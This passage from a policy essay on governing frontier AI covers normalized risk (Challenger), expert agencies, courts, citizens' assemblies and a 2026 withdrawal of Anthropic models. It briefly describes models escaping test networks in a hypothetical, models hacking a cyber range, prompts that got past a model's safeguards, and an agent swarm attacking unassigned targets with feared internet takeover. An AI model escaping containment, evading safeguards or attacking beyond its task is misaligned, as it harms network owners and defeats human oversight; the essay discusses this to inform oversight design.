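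Collecting reports doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when helicopters and airliners had come too close there, including 85 when they had come extremely close. Helicopters had kept flying the same route even though the institution already held these records.

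### When everyone gets used to a danger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed the rules, though many people had blamed them for ignoring the rules to keep to a schedule.

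Under the original design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings, but in 1981 engineers found that it had burned one on the shuttle's second flight. They investigated, decided that there was still a margin of safety, wrote this down and flew again. After more flights with burned rings, they came to expect the damage. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Each decision looked reasonable given the one before, and every reviewer in the chain had also got used to the problem.

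On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that it was too cold to fly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had seen a lot of soot behind the seals after the coldest previous flight, but he couldn't calculate how much difference the cold made. NASA expected numbers, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. So people working in a culture with excellent records and constant reviews ignored the kind of practical knowledge that Polanyi and Scott say institutions need.

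The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights. The second was Columbia in 2003, after NASA had got used to foam hitting the shuttle during launch. Vaughan said that NASA never called her about her book, though many other people did.

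AI companies could easily go the same way. Suppose a model escapes its test network once in 500 runs and does nothing harmful. The testers investigate, write a careful report and carry on. The next model escapes once in 100 runs. By the fifth model, escapes are a routine line in the safety report. Someone who read only the fifth report would probably be horrified, which is a good reason to have it reviewed by someone who hasn't read the earlier ones.

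Small groups can go wrong much faster. The psychologist Irving Janis gave "groupthink" its modern meaning when he used it to explain how President Kennedy's clever advisers talked themselves into the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Some of them had doubts but didn't want to break the consensus. Laboratory tests of Janis's theory have had mixed results, but the same thing could plausibly happen in a company where everyone is excited about a launch.

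Institutions are also slow. Polanyi noted that quantum theory took eleven years to win final acceptance, and that chemists rejected his own theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces for decades. He still thought science needed its orthodoxy to keep out cranks. If a government waited eleven years for experts to agree about the hacking model, the model would be obsolete before it was regulated. Lippmann saw this problem in Plato's story of the ship, where there is no time during a mutiny to teach the sailors to recognise a good navigator. "Education is a matter of years, the emergency a matter of hours," he wrote. Sometimes an official has to act on the best guess of whoever is available. Those guesses will be better if the institution has already run drills and decided who can overrule whom.

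### Secretive companies and knowledgeable machines

If knowledge depends on open criticism, then secrecy should make it worse. Polanyi predicted that progress would stop if scientists were completely cut off from one another. AI has progressed extraordinarily fast even as the leading companies have disclosed less and less about how they train their models, which is evidence against a simple version of his claim. But these companies have a great deal of money, and they aren't completely isolated, since their staff change jobs and read one another's papers. Each company is also big enough to contain its own scientific community.

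A company can find out whether its new model is better at mathematics, and its customers will soon tell it if it's wrong. It gets much weaker feedback about rare dangers, or about harm to people who aren't its customers. Secrecy should therefore damage knowledge about safety more than it slows progress in general. If that is right, companies will repeat one another's accidents, and outsiders will keep discovering dangers that someone inside a company already knew about. Nobody can test this properly without a record of near misses, which is one more reason to start keeping one.

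Knowledge is also moving into AI systems themselves. A model can do things that neither it nor its makers can fully explain, much as a cyclist can ride without being able to explain exactly how. A model can also be copied exactly and kept indefinitely, so its knowledge will remain after the staff leave, though for now nobody can interpret most of it.

Hayek's argument that no central authority can gather everyone's local knowledge gets weaker if the same model is used in thousands of hospitals and has information about what happens in each. The company that runs it, or the model itself, might then have local details, such as which scanner crashes and which ward shares a password. The case for independent checks gets stronger, because so much would depend on one source. Peer review would lose much of its value if every reviewer consulted the same model. Institutions would need models from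 different companies, and some people who could still do the work without a model.

People lose skills they stop using. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it had found that they were making more mistakes in manual flight. An AI company could likewise have its staff run some safety tests without help from AI. They would be slower and would miss things a model would catch, but the practice would give them a better chance of noticing when a model's test report was nonsense.

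## Expert agencies with limited legal powers

A legislature that wants trained people in place before an emergency can set up an agency, give it a goal and some powers, and let it choose the means. The Bank of England has set interest rates this way since 1997. The government picks the target, currently 2% annual inflation, and a committee of nine votes on the interest rate it thinks will hit it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to write the chancellor an open letter explaining why. Ministers can't dismiss committee members for raising rates before an election. The Treasury can override the committee in extreme economic circumstances, but it has to do so openly.

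An agency for frontier models could work in much the same way. Elected legislators would decide how much risk from something like the hacking model the public should bear, and the agency's testers would determine which releases stay within that limit. Courts could stop the agency if it exceeded its powers. The economic models of delegation also support this kind of arrangement, since limiting an expert's choices can work better than either using the expert only as an adviser or letting the expert decide freely.

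### Institutions that rule because they know

In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey defends rule by "specialized institutions", which have the best available knowledge of a subject that isn't mainly political, such as epidemics or the climate. Nobody outside the institution could work this knowledge out, and often no single member understands all of it. The institution also gives orders that the state enforces. Most supporters of expert agencies think the agencies' authority comes from the legislature, but Jeffrey argues that a specialized institution's authority comes from its expertise, so its orders would bind people even if no elected official had approved them.

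By that definition the Bank of England is not a specialized institution, and Jeffrey accepts that American agencies arguably aren't either. She imagines merging the National Weather Service with FEMA, the disaster agency, so that a finding by forecasters would automatically trigger FEMA's emergency powers. But Congress would have to pass a law to merge them and could later repeal it, so the arrangement looks like ordinary delegation. Her main real-world example is the World Trade Organization, which ruled on the European Union's ban on seal products. She thinks the WTO had the final say because it was the expert body. But governments had agreed by treaty to accept its rulings, and the WTO accepted the ban's aim on grounds of public morals, about which trade experts have no special knowledge.

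Jeffrey is more persuasive about the danger of this kind of rule. If an institution has a right to be both believed and obeyed, citizens seem to have no reasonable way to object. She compares them to students whose laboratory director tells them their experiment will fail and forbids them to run it. They can't reasonably doubt the director without evidence, and they can't get the evidence without running the experiment. In Liberia's Ebola epidemic of 2014, people who wanted to keep their traditional burials were in a similar position, and many disobeyed.

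Jeffrey proposes that orders offer people a choice that depends on their values. An AI agency might tell hospitals to install a patch within 30 days or, if they would rather not risk breaking an old scanner, to disconnect it from the network. Jeffrey admits that the options can be unfair. If the Liberian government had told people to evacuate or pay a fine, those with religious reasons to stay would have had to pay to do so, and some couldn't have afforded it. She therefore adds a requirement to protect such groups.

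This rule works well for telling hospitals what to do, but it doesn't help with the decision to release the hacking model. A patient can't choose to live in a country where the company kept the model in-house. Someone has to make one decision for everyone, and expertise alone doesn't give them the right to make it.

### Which decisions to hand over

In "Bureaucrats or Politicians?", published in two parts in 2007 and 2008, the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini ask which tasks voters should want unelected officials to do. They assume that both politicians and officials are self-interested. Politicians want to be re-elected, and officials want a reputation for ability. In their model, results depend on ability, effort and luck, and outsiders see only the results.

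In a simplified version of the model, ability and luck each vary with a standard deviation of 1, and a politician keeps office if the results are better than average. Extra effort of 0.1 then raises the chance of re-election by about 2.8 percentage points. If the task is so technical that ability varies twice as much, the same effort raises it by only 1.8 points, because ability will usually decide whether the results are above average. An official who wants to look able, however, has more reason to work hard on the technical task, because observers credit ability with four-fifths of any unexpected success, up from half when ability and luck vary equally.

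Alesina and Tabellini conclude that officials are better suited than politicians to technical tasks that depend more on ability than on effort, and to tasks where politicians would be short-sighted or powerful interests have a lot at stake. Politicians are better when the public's wishes are uncertain or likely to change, or when a policy has losers whom the government should compensate. Testing whether the hacking model can break into a network is clearly a job for officials, but deciding whether banks should get their patches if hospitals would lose out is not. However, when politicians choose which tasks to delegate, they don't necessarily choose the right ones.

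Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, gives stricter conditions in *Unelected Power* (2018). He was defending an institution he had helped to run, but he worried that central banks had acquired too much power after the financial crisis of 2008. The main conditions he sets for an agency insulated from everyday politics fit interest rates much better than AI:

| Tucker's condition | Interest rates | Releases of frontier models |
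|---|---|---|
| Legislators can state a goal and monitor progress towards it | Yes | Not yet |
| The public's preferences are settled | Mostly, since few people want high inflation | For catastrophes, but not for smaller harms or delays |
| Politicians would struggle to keep their own promises | Yes, especially before elections | Yes, especially if a rival country is catching up |
| The agency's tools work, and outside experts can judge its work | Mostly | Partly, since outsiders often can't examine the models |
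| The agency won't make big choices about values or about who gains and loses | Mostly, though savers and borrowers may disagree | Only if legislators make those choices first |

Tucker also wants the agency to publish the principles it will follow, and the legislature to decide in advance what happens in an emergency. Under his conditions, an AI agency could have independent testers now, but it should get independent power over releases only to guard against the few dangers that nearly everyone wants to prevent.

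### What central banks show

Economists had a theoretical reason to expect independent central banks to do well. A government that has promised low inflation is tempted to let prices rise before an election, because unexpected inflation can briefly create jobs. Firms and workers learn to expect this and set higher prices and wages in advance, so the country ends up with more inflation and no extra jobs. Officials who don't need votes can keep the promise more easily.

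In an early study, published in 1993, Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and more than 7% in New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least. Independence had no clear link with growth or unemployment, so countries seemed able to lower inflation without giving up growth or jobs.

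But 16 countries is a small sample, and they differed in other ways. The economist Adam Posen argued that countries with powerful financial industries, which dislike inflation, tended to get both low inflation and independent central banks. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little about inflation once they accounted for factors such as openness to trade and past inflation. In 2008 Sven-Olov Daunfeldt and Xavier de Luna found that inflation had mostly fallen before governments made their central banks independent, which weakens the case that independence caused the fall. However, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled the published studies in 2010 and still found a real effect after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

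Independence therefore probably helps, but by less than the comparison of 16 countries suggested, and only if it exists in practice. Turkey's central bank was independent by law, but President Erdoğan replaced its governor three times between 2019 and 2021, once just after a large rise in interest rates. Official inflation passed 85% in 2022. Independent central banks also made mistakes that year. Inflation reached 9% in the United States and 11% in Britain, and the public could see that the banks had missed their targets.

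An AI agency would have no comparable number. Suppose legislators said that the risk of a catastrophe must not exceed 1% a year, and the agency carelessly let it rise to 5%. The country would still have a 60% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years, compared with 90% if the agency had done its job, so legislators could learn very little from a clean record. They could count smaller harms instead, such as successful attacks on hospitals, but those also depend on the hospitals and the criminals. An agency blamed for every successful attack but never for delays would have a reason to block everything.

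For now, a legislature would have to judge an AI agency mainly by how it works. It could ask, for instance, whether the agency tested every company's models the same way and whether outsiders who repeated its tests got the same results.

### The bodies that exist now

Britain's AI Security Institute is good at investigating AI models but has no power to act on what it finds. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute disclosed the test's limits: it had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start.

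A minister deciding what to do about the hacking model would want this kind of report. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra the month before. The institute can test only what companies agree to share, and it could not have stopped the release.

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 it agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also can't block a release or require companies to take part. It has less protection from politicians than its job requires. In June officials told it to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst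 Possible Time*. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The European Union has come closest to connecting independent experts to real powers. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI companies. The panel can send the European Commission, the EU's executive, a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information, test the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. The act gave the Commission these powers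 from August 2026. The Commission may also ignore the panel's alerts, so the experts have influence without political authority.

The United Nations panel is purely advisory. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members serve for three years and produce an annual summary of the evidence, which must be useful to policymakers but can't prescribe policy. That restriction makes it easier for rival governments to support the panel, but it also means the panel can't tell any of them to block a model.

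Congress once had its own expert agency, the Office of Technology Assessment. Set up in 1972, it had about 200 staff at its height and produced some 750 studies. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from each chamber, and its reports usually set out options instead of recommending one. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, which found that the chance of a near-perfect space-based defence against nuclear missiles was too remote to be the basis for national policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but after having other experts review it, the office stood by it.

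In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut spending stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year. Critics also said that its reports took too long and that some favoured Democrats. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so legislators could revive it just by funding it again. Experts can serve politicians of both parties for two decades, as the office did, and still depend on a legislature that wants their advice.

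### Amodei's aviation model

None of these bodies except the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed an American agency that could. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that the rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough, and that the government should treat frontier models more like aircraft. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pass tests for four dangers:

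1. Hacking.
2. Help with biological weapons.
3. Loss of human control over AI.
4. Automated AI research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner.

A government agency would do the testing, or the government would authorise and inspect private organisations to do it. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of these four dangers. Amodei also wants secure storage for models, prompt reports of accidents and safeguards against political favouritism.

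The narrow scope is the best part of the proposal. Nearly everyone wants to prevent these dangers, and officials could not block a model because they disliked its politics. The proposal would also apply to Anthropic's own models, which makes it harder to dismiss as an attempt at regulatory capture. But the fourth danger is much vaguer than the others. A model that speeds up AI research might bring forward all of AI's benefits as well as all of its risks, and an agency that could block it for that reason would be deciding how fast the whole field should move.

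The comparison with aviation makes AI testing look better than it is. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate the likelihood of such a failure from the failure rates of the parts, and they can check whether their estimates are roughly right against millions of flights. Nobody can yet make and check such an estimate for a frontier model.

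Aviation also shows how a regulator can rely too heavily on the companies it oversees. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that few pilots knew about repeatedly pushed the nose down. Private testers of AI could have a similar problem. If companies choose and pay them, lenient testers will get more work, as happened with the agencies that rated mortgage bonds before 2008. A government could avoid some of this problem by assigning the testers itself.

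### The order of 12 June 2026

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* dates Amodei's essay to 10 June. Two days later, the government used a law written for another purpose to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while a few trusted organisations got Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to defend their networks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

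Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with senior officials on 11 June. At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

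Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Department of Commerce privately tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something. Officials often send such letters to firms that sell chip-making equipment to China. Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, though the letter applied to nearly all foreigners. It also invoked a power under a 2018 law on emerging technologies. One export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

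Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the export rules cover access to Fable. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology can legally count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Users send Fable questions and get answers, but never see the model's code or the numbers that make it work. The government's best reply is that a foreign company could ask millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the rules don't treat sharing ordinary compiled software as releasing the technology behind it, even though skilled programmers can work out, with effort, how the software was written. One customer sued on 23 June.

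The letter gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described one narrow trick to it, and only verbally. The trick amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that rival models could find them too. The news site Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of using the trick, but it couldn't say why they suspected this. Anthropic said that officials had never mentioned this suspicion.

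Nolan (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. According to David Sacks, a White House adviser, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when he refused. Other officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. Amodei was able to argue by phone that the trick was narrow. The two sides may mostly have disagreed about whether there was anything serious to fix.

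Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Nobody has shown that it did, but an order with no published reasons invites that suspicion. The order also annoyed American allies, whose companies and hospitals had started to use the models. A week earlier, the White House had told its own security agencies to make sure that no AI supplier could cut them off.

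More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, and Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

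Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocked the trick more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to show how to exploit one flaw, and Anthropic said that all eight other models it tried could do the same, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and a share of its computing power for research. The company had an obvious interest in finding that the order was unnecessary, but an independent tester could check its results in an afternoon.

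The government's evidence is harder to check. In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said CAISI was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, before and after the change. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a flaw. But the government never published the assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts recommended the order, opposed it or never saw it.

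### What a statute would have changed

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The members asked who had tested the models, whether rival models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would have to do to get its models back. A good statute would make officials answer most of these questions before or soon after acting.

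The comparison with rival models might have mattered most. If Anthropic's tests were right, criminals could get everything they lost when Fable was withdrawn from a cheaper model. The government could have publicly proved Anthropic wrong if the tests were mistaken. A statute about dangerous models would also have addressed the right danger. Export law is concerned with foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the trick.

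A statutory process can be fast. In an emergency, the FAA can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether the emergency is real, and the board must rule within five days. On that timetable, Anthropic would have had an independent ruling by 19 June, eleven days before the controls ended. The model would have stayed off during the review, in case the trick was as dangerous as officials feared.

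Even with a perfect procedure, someone would still have to decide how much hacking ability is too much. A lawful agency might also have ordered the same withdrawal and been wrong. And officials could still have used export law unless Congress told them not to. The 2018 law already had a process for consulting other agencies and the public about emerging technologies, but it also allowed temporary controls, the power Lutnick cited. Kessler said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process for sharing models, so companies may reasonably question how voluntary it is.

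### What American courts allow

If Congress created an AI agency, judges would have more say over its work than they would have had a few years ago. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. They can still give weight to an agency's experience, and they mostly defer to the agency on facts.

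So if a law told an agency to block models that pose a "serious cyber risk", the agency's test results would still count for a lot, but a judge would decide whether "cyber risk" covers a model that only finds flaws and can't exploit them. Congress can avoid some of this by expressly giving the agency the power to define a term. That is hard to do well in a field where the important terms may be two years old. Judges also know less about AI than the agency's staff. On the other hand, the argument about whether using Fable is an "export" shows why an agency shouldn't have the last word on its own powers. (Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on reviewing agencies, so even that argument is difficult to bring to court.)

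The other ruling came on 29 June 2026, the day before the controls on Fable ended. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission because her service didn't fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court decided that this protection violated the separation of powers and overturned a 1935 precedent. The vote was 6–3, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* predicts that the ruling will cover other commissions that can sue, make binding rules and judge cases.

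An agency that could block the hacking model would almost certainly be in that group. The president could dismiss its head for blocking a friend's model or for failing to block an opponent's. Amodei asked for protection against favouritism, but the most obvious form, a rule against dismissing officials without good cause, is no longer available. Jeffrey's idea of having scientists choose agency heads whom presidents can't remove is even less feasible.

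The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is an exception. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", and gave the Fed as an example, according to Ballotpedia. On the same day, the court ruled 5–4 against Trump's attempt to remove Fed governor Lisa Cook, but on the narrow ground that the administration hadn't let her argue her case, the National Constitution Center reports. An AI agency would struggle to claim the same exception, because telling companies what they may sell is much closer to the Federal Trade Commission's work than to the Fed's.

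Someone who thinks elected officials should control AI policy might reasonably welcome the ruling, because voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. But a president who can dismiss the testers can also influence what they find, which makes it harder for voters to judge what the president did with the findings.

These limits apply to federal agencies that use executive power. Britain could protect the head of its AI Security Institute with an ordinary act of Parliament, and an American state could do the same for its own agency if its constitution allowed. Congress could also put the testers in its own branch, where the Office of Technology Assessment used to be. Those testers couldn't block a release, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give executive power to officials it can remove. But Congress could require companies to let them test the hacking model,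 and the president couldn't fire them over the results. The official with the power to block the model would still work for the president, and would have to explain any decision that went against the test results.

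## Citizens' panels advised by experts

An agency can test whether an AI model stays within a limit on risk, but someone else has to choose the limit. One proposal is to ask a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Experts appear only as witnesses. For example, they explain how well a model can hack, and the members discuss how much of that danger is worth accepting.

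### How an assembly works

Whoever pays for an assembly usually chooses its question, and that choice can exclude other important questions before the members meet. Members asked to discuss labels for AI-written text, for example, will probably never discuss whether a company should release a frontier model.

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva to hold an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland, using a lottery to select members. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses from the federal statistics office, and 734 people filled in a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and 40 got a seat.

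The final draw used stratification, which means weighting the selection to make the group resemble the population. People with a university education made up 49% of the volunteers but got only 15 of the 40 seats, so about 17% of them were selected, compared with 28% of the other volunteers. However, stratification can correct only for traits that the organisers ask about. Fewer than 3% of those invited volunteered, and people who give up two weekends to talk about AI may feel more strongly about it than the rest of the population.

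The members then learn about the subject. Organisers influence this stage most because they normally pick the witnesses. An assembly on the hacking model would get a different impression from the model's developer and two banks than from hospitals. Organisers can reduce their influence by letting rival camps nominate witnesses and members call their own.

Members talk mostly in small groups, where a facilitator tries to stop confident members from dominating. The panel chooses priorities, drafts proposals and approves a final text. Facilitators can leave out an awkward point when they summarise a discussion, and lawyers can change a proposal when they turn it into legal language. The voting rule also affects the content, since a proposal that needs 80% support will usually be blander than one that needs a simple majority.

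France's climate convention of 2019–20 had several of these problems. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) reports that some of the convention's 150 members felt experts were steering them, particularly when the experts' advice conflicted with their own priorities. Activists also lobbied members near the venue.

Officials usually don't have to act on a panel's recommendations. President Macron promised to submit the French members' proposals "without a filter" to parliament, to a referendum or for direct adoption. The members made 149 proposals, but the government's 2021 climate law weakened several of the main ones. The German-speaking part of Belgium has a better arrangement. A permanent council of citizens picks the topics for assemblies, and the regional parliament must give reasons if it rejects a recommendation.

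### Trials on AI

The Swiss members made 20 proposals about the role of the state, education, work, labelling and responsible practices. They wanted a federal AI office and limits on what AI systems can decide by themselves. They also asked for long-term research funding, a convenient request for the guests of a research centre. (To be fair, 57% of people in the earlier survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, and only 10% trusted technology companies.)

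Some of the proposals already had public support. In the survey, 70% of respondents wanted the authorities to regulate AI development strictly. The survey took place before the assembly, so it can't show whether four days of discussion changed anyone's mind. Policymakers did not have to act on the proposals, which the organisers offered them as a "compass".

Ireland held a smaller exercise on AI in healthcare. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), 24 people met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations, including one for strong legislation. An Irish parliamentary committee later recommended a citizens' assembly on AI policy in general.

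A deliberative poll is better at measuring changes of opinion, because organisers ask members the same questions before and after they deliberate, ideally alongside a control group that does not take part. These changes can be large. When more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing politics in 2019, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return legally fell from 79% to 40%. A change that big suggests that people were listening to one another, and also that whoever writes the briefing papers has a lot of power.

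Meta has run some of the largest deliberations organised by a company. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore describes a 2022 forum in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Forums in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people, discussed generative AI. Most participants in 2023 were willing to let chatbots sound human or use past conversations, as long as users knew about it, but Meta was not obliged to follow this advice.

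In a study published in 2024, Google DeepMind tested whether an AI system could do the mediator's job. The system drafted a group statement from participants' opinions and revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. Such a system is useful for finding a compromise, but a group can still agree on something false.

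Anthropic's best-known public consultation is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. A test model trained on the results gave less biased answers in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. The public's list also included "AI should be more convenient". The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of deliberation, blames the organisers for this, saying they didn't explain enough to the participants. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its models, which a small internal team had written with input from the model and a few outside experts.

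In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of its users, in 159 countries, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews took only a week, but the participants never heard one another's reasons, and the project left out people who avoid the company's products.

California also sought a large number of participants rather than a random sample. From May 2026 every resident could take part in its online programme on AI. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three most popular themes: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The state says the recommendations will help guide policy, but that doesn't commit it to adopting any of them.

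### How much power a panel gets

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, sort such exercises by how much power the organiser gives up. For a company's rules about releasing models, their six "Democracy Levels" would look like this:

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone |
| 1 | A panel gives advice, and the company uses it as it likes |
| 2 | A panel writes rules, which take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
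| 3 | The panel's rules bind the company |
| 4 | A set event, such as the completion of a new model, automatically starts a binding process |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold these processes |

They place Meta's AI forums at level 1 and say Anthropic's 2023 experiment arguably belongs there too, although Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model it released. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about individual posts, is at level 4, but it was never meant to represent the public. They therefore judge the quality of a process separately from its power, and warn that a company could bind itself to a bad decision by giving real power to an uninformed or unrepresentative panel.

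Critics worry more about panels with no power. In 2023 OpenAI's programme on "democratic inputs" paid ten teams to test ways of consulting the public, but the work had no connection to the company's decisions about releases. The Odyssean Institute says the programme looked like market research presented as a public good. Landemore, who advised the programme, agrees that it fell far short of what a company of OpenAI's reach could have supported. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks more participation is the wrong remedy, partly because it uses so many resources. He would rather make existing government agencies more democratic.

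Ovadya and colleagues reply that early exercises teach organisations how to run better ones, and that clear levels make it easier to catch a company exaggerating how democratic it is. The second point is good, but the first would be more convincing if companies were moving up the levels. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, for example, gave the public less of a role than its 2023 experiment had. A company that holds a forum and ignores it may even be worse than one that never holds one, because it can cite the forum when legislators propose binding rules.

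### The calls to slow down

The argument about public panels became more urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since the summer. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

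Dario Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not ask for a halt. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and also promised evaluators this access. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea too, though *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the other leaders didn't help work out the details.

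*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls, between 55% and 77% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) says that embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic. It also proposes five principles for legislation, which include risk assessments and speed limits on self-improving AI, but do not include public deliberation.

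### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

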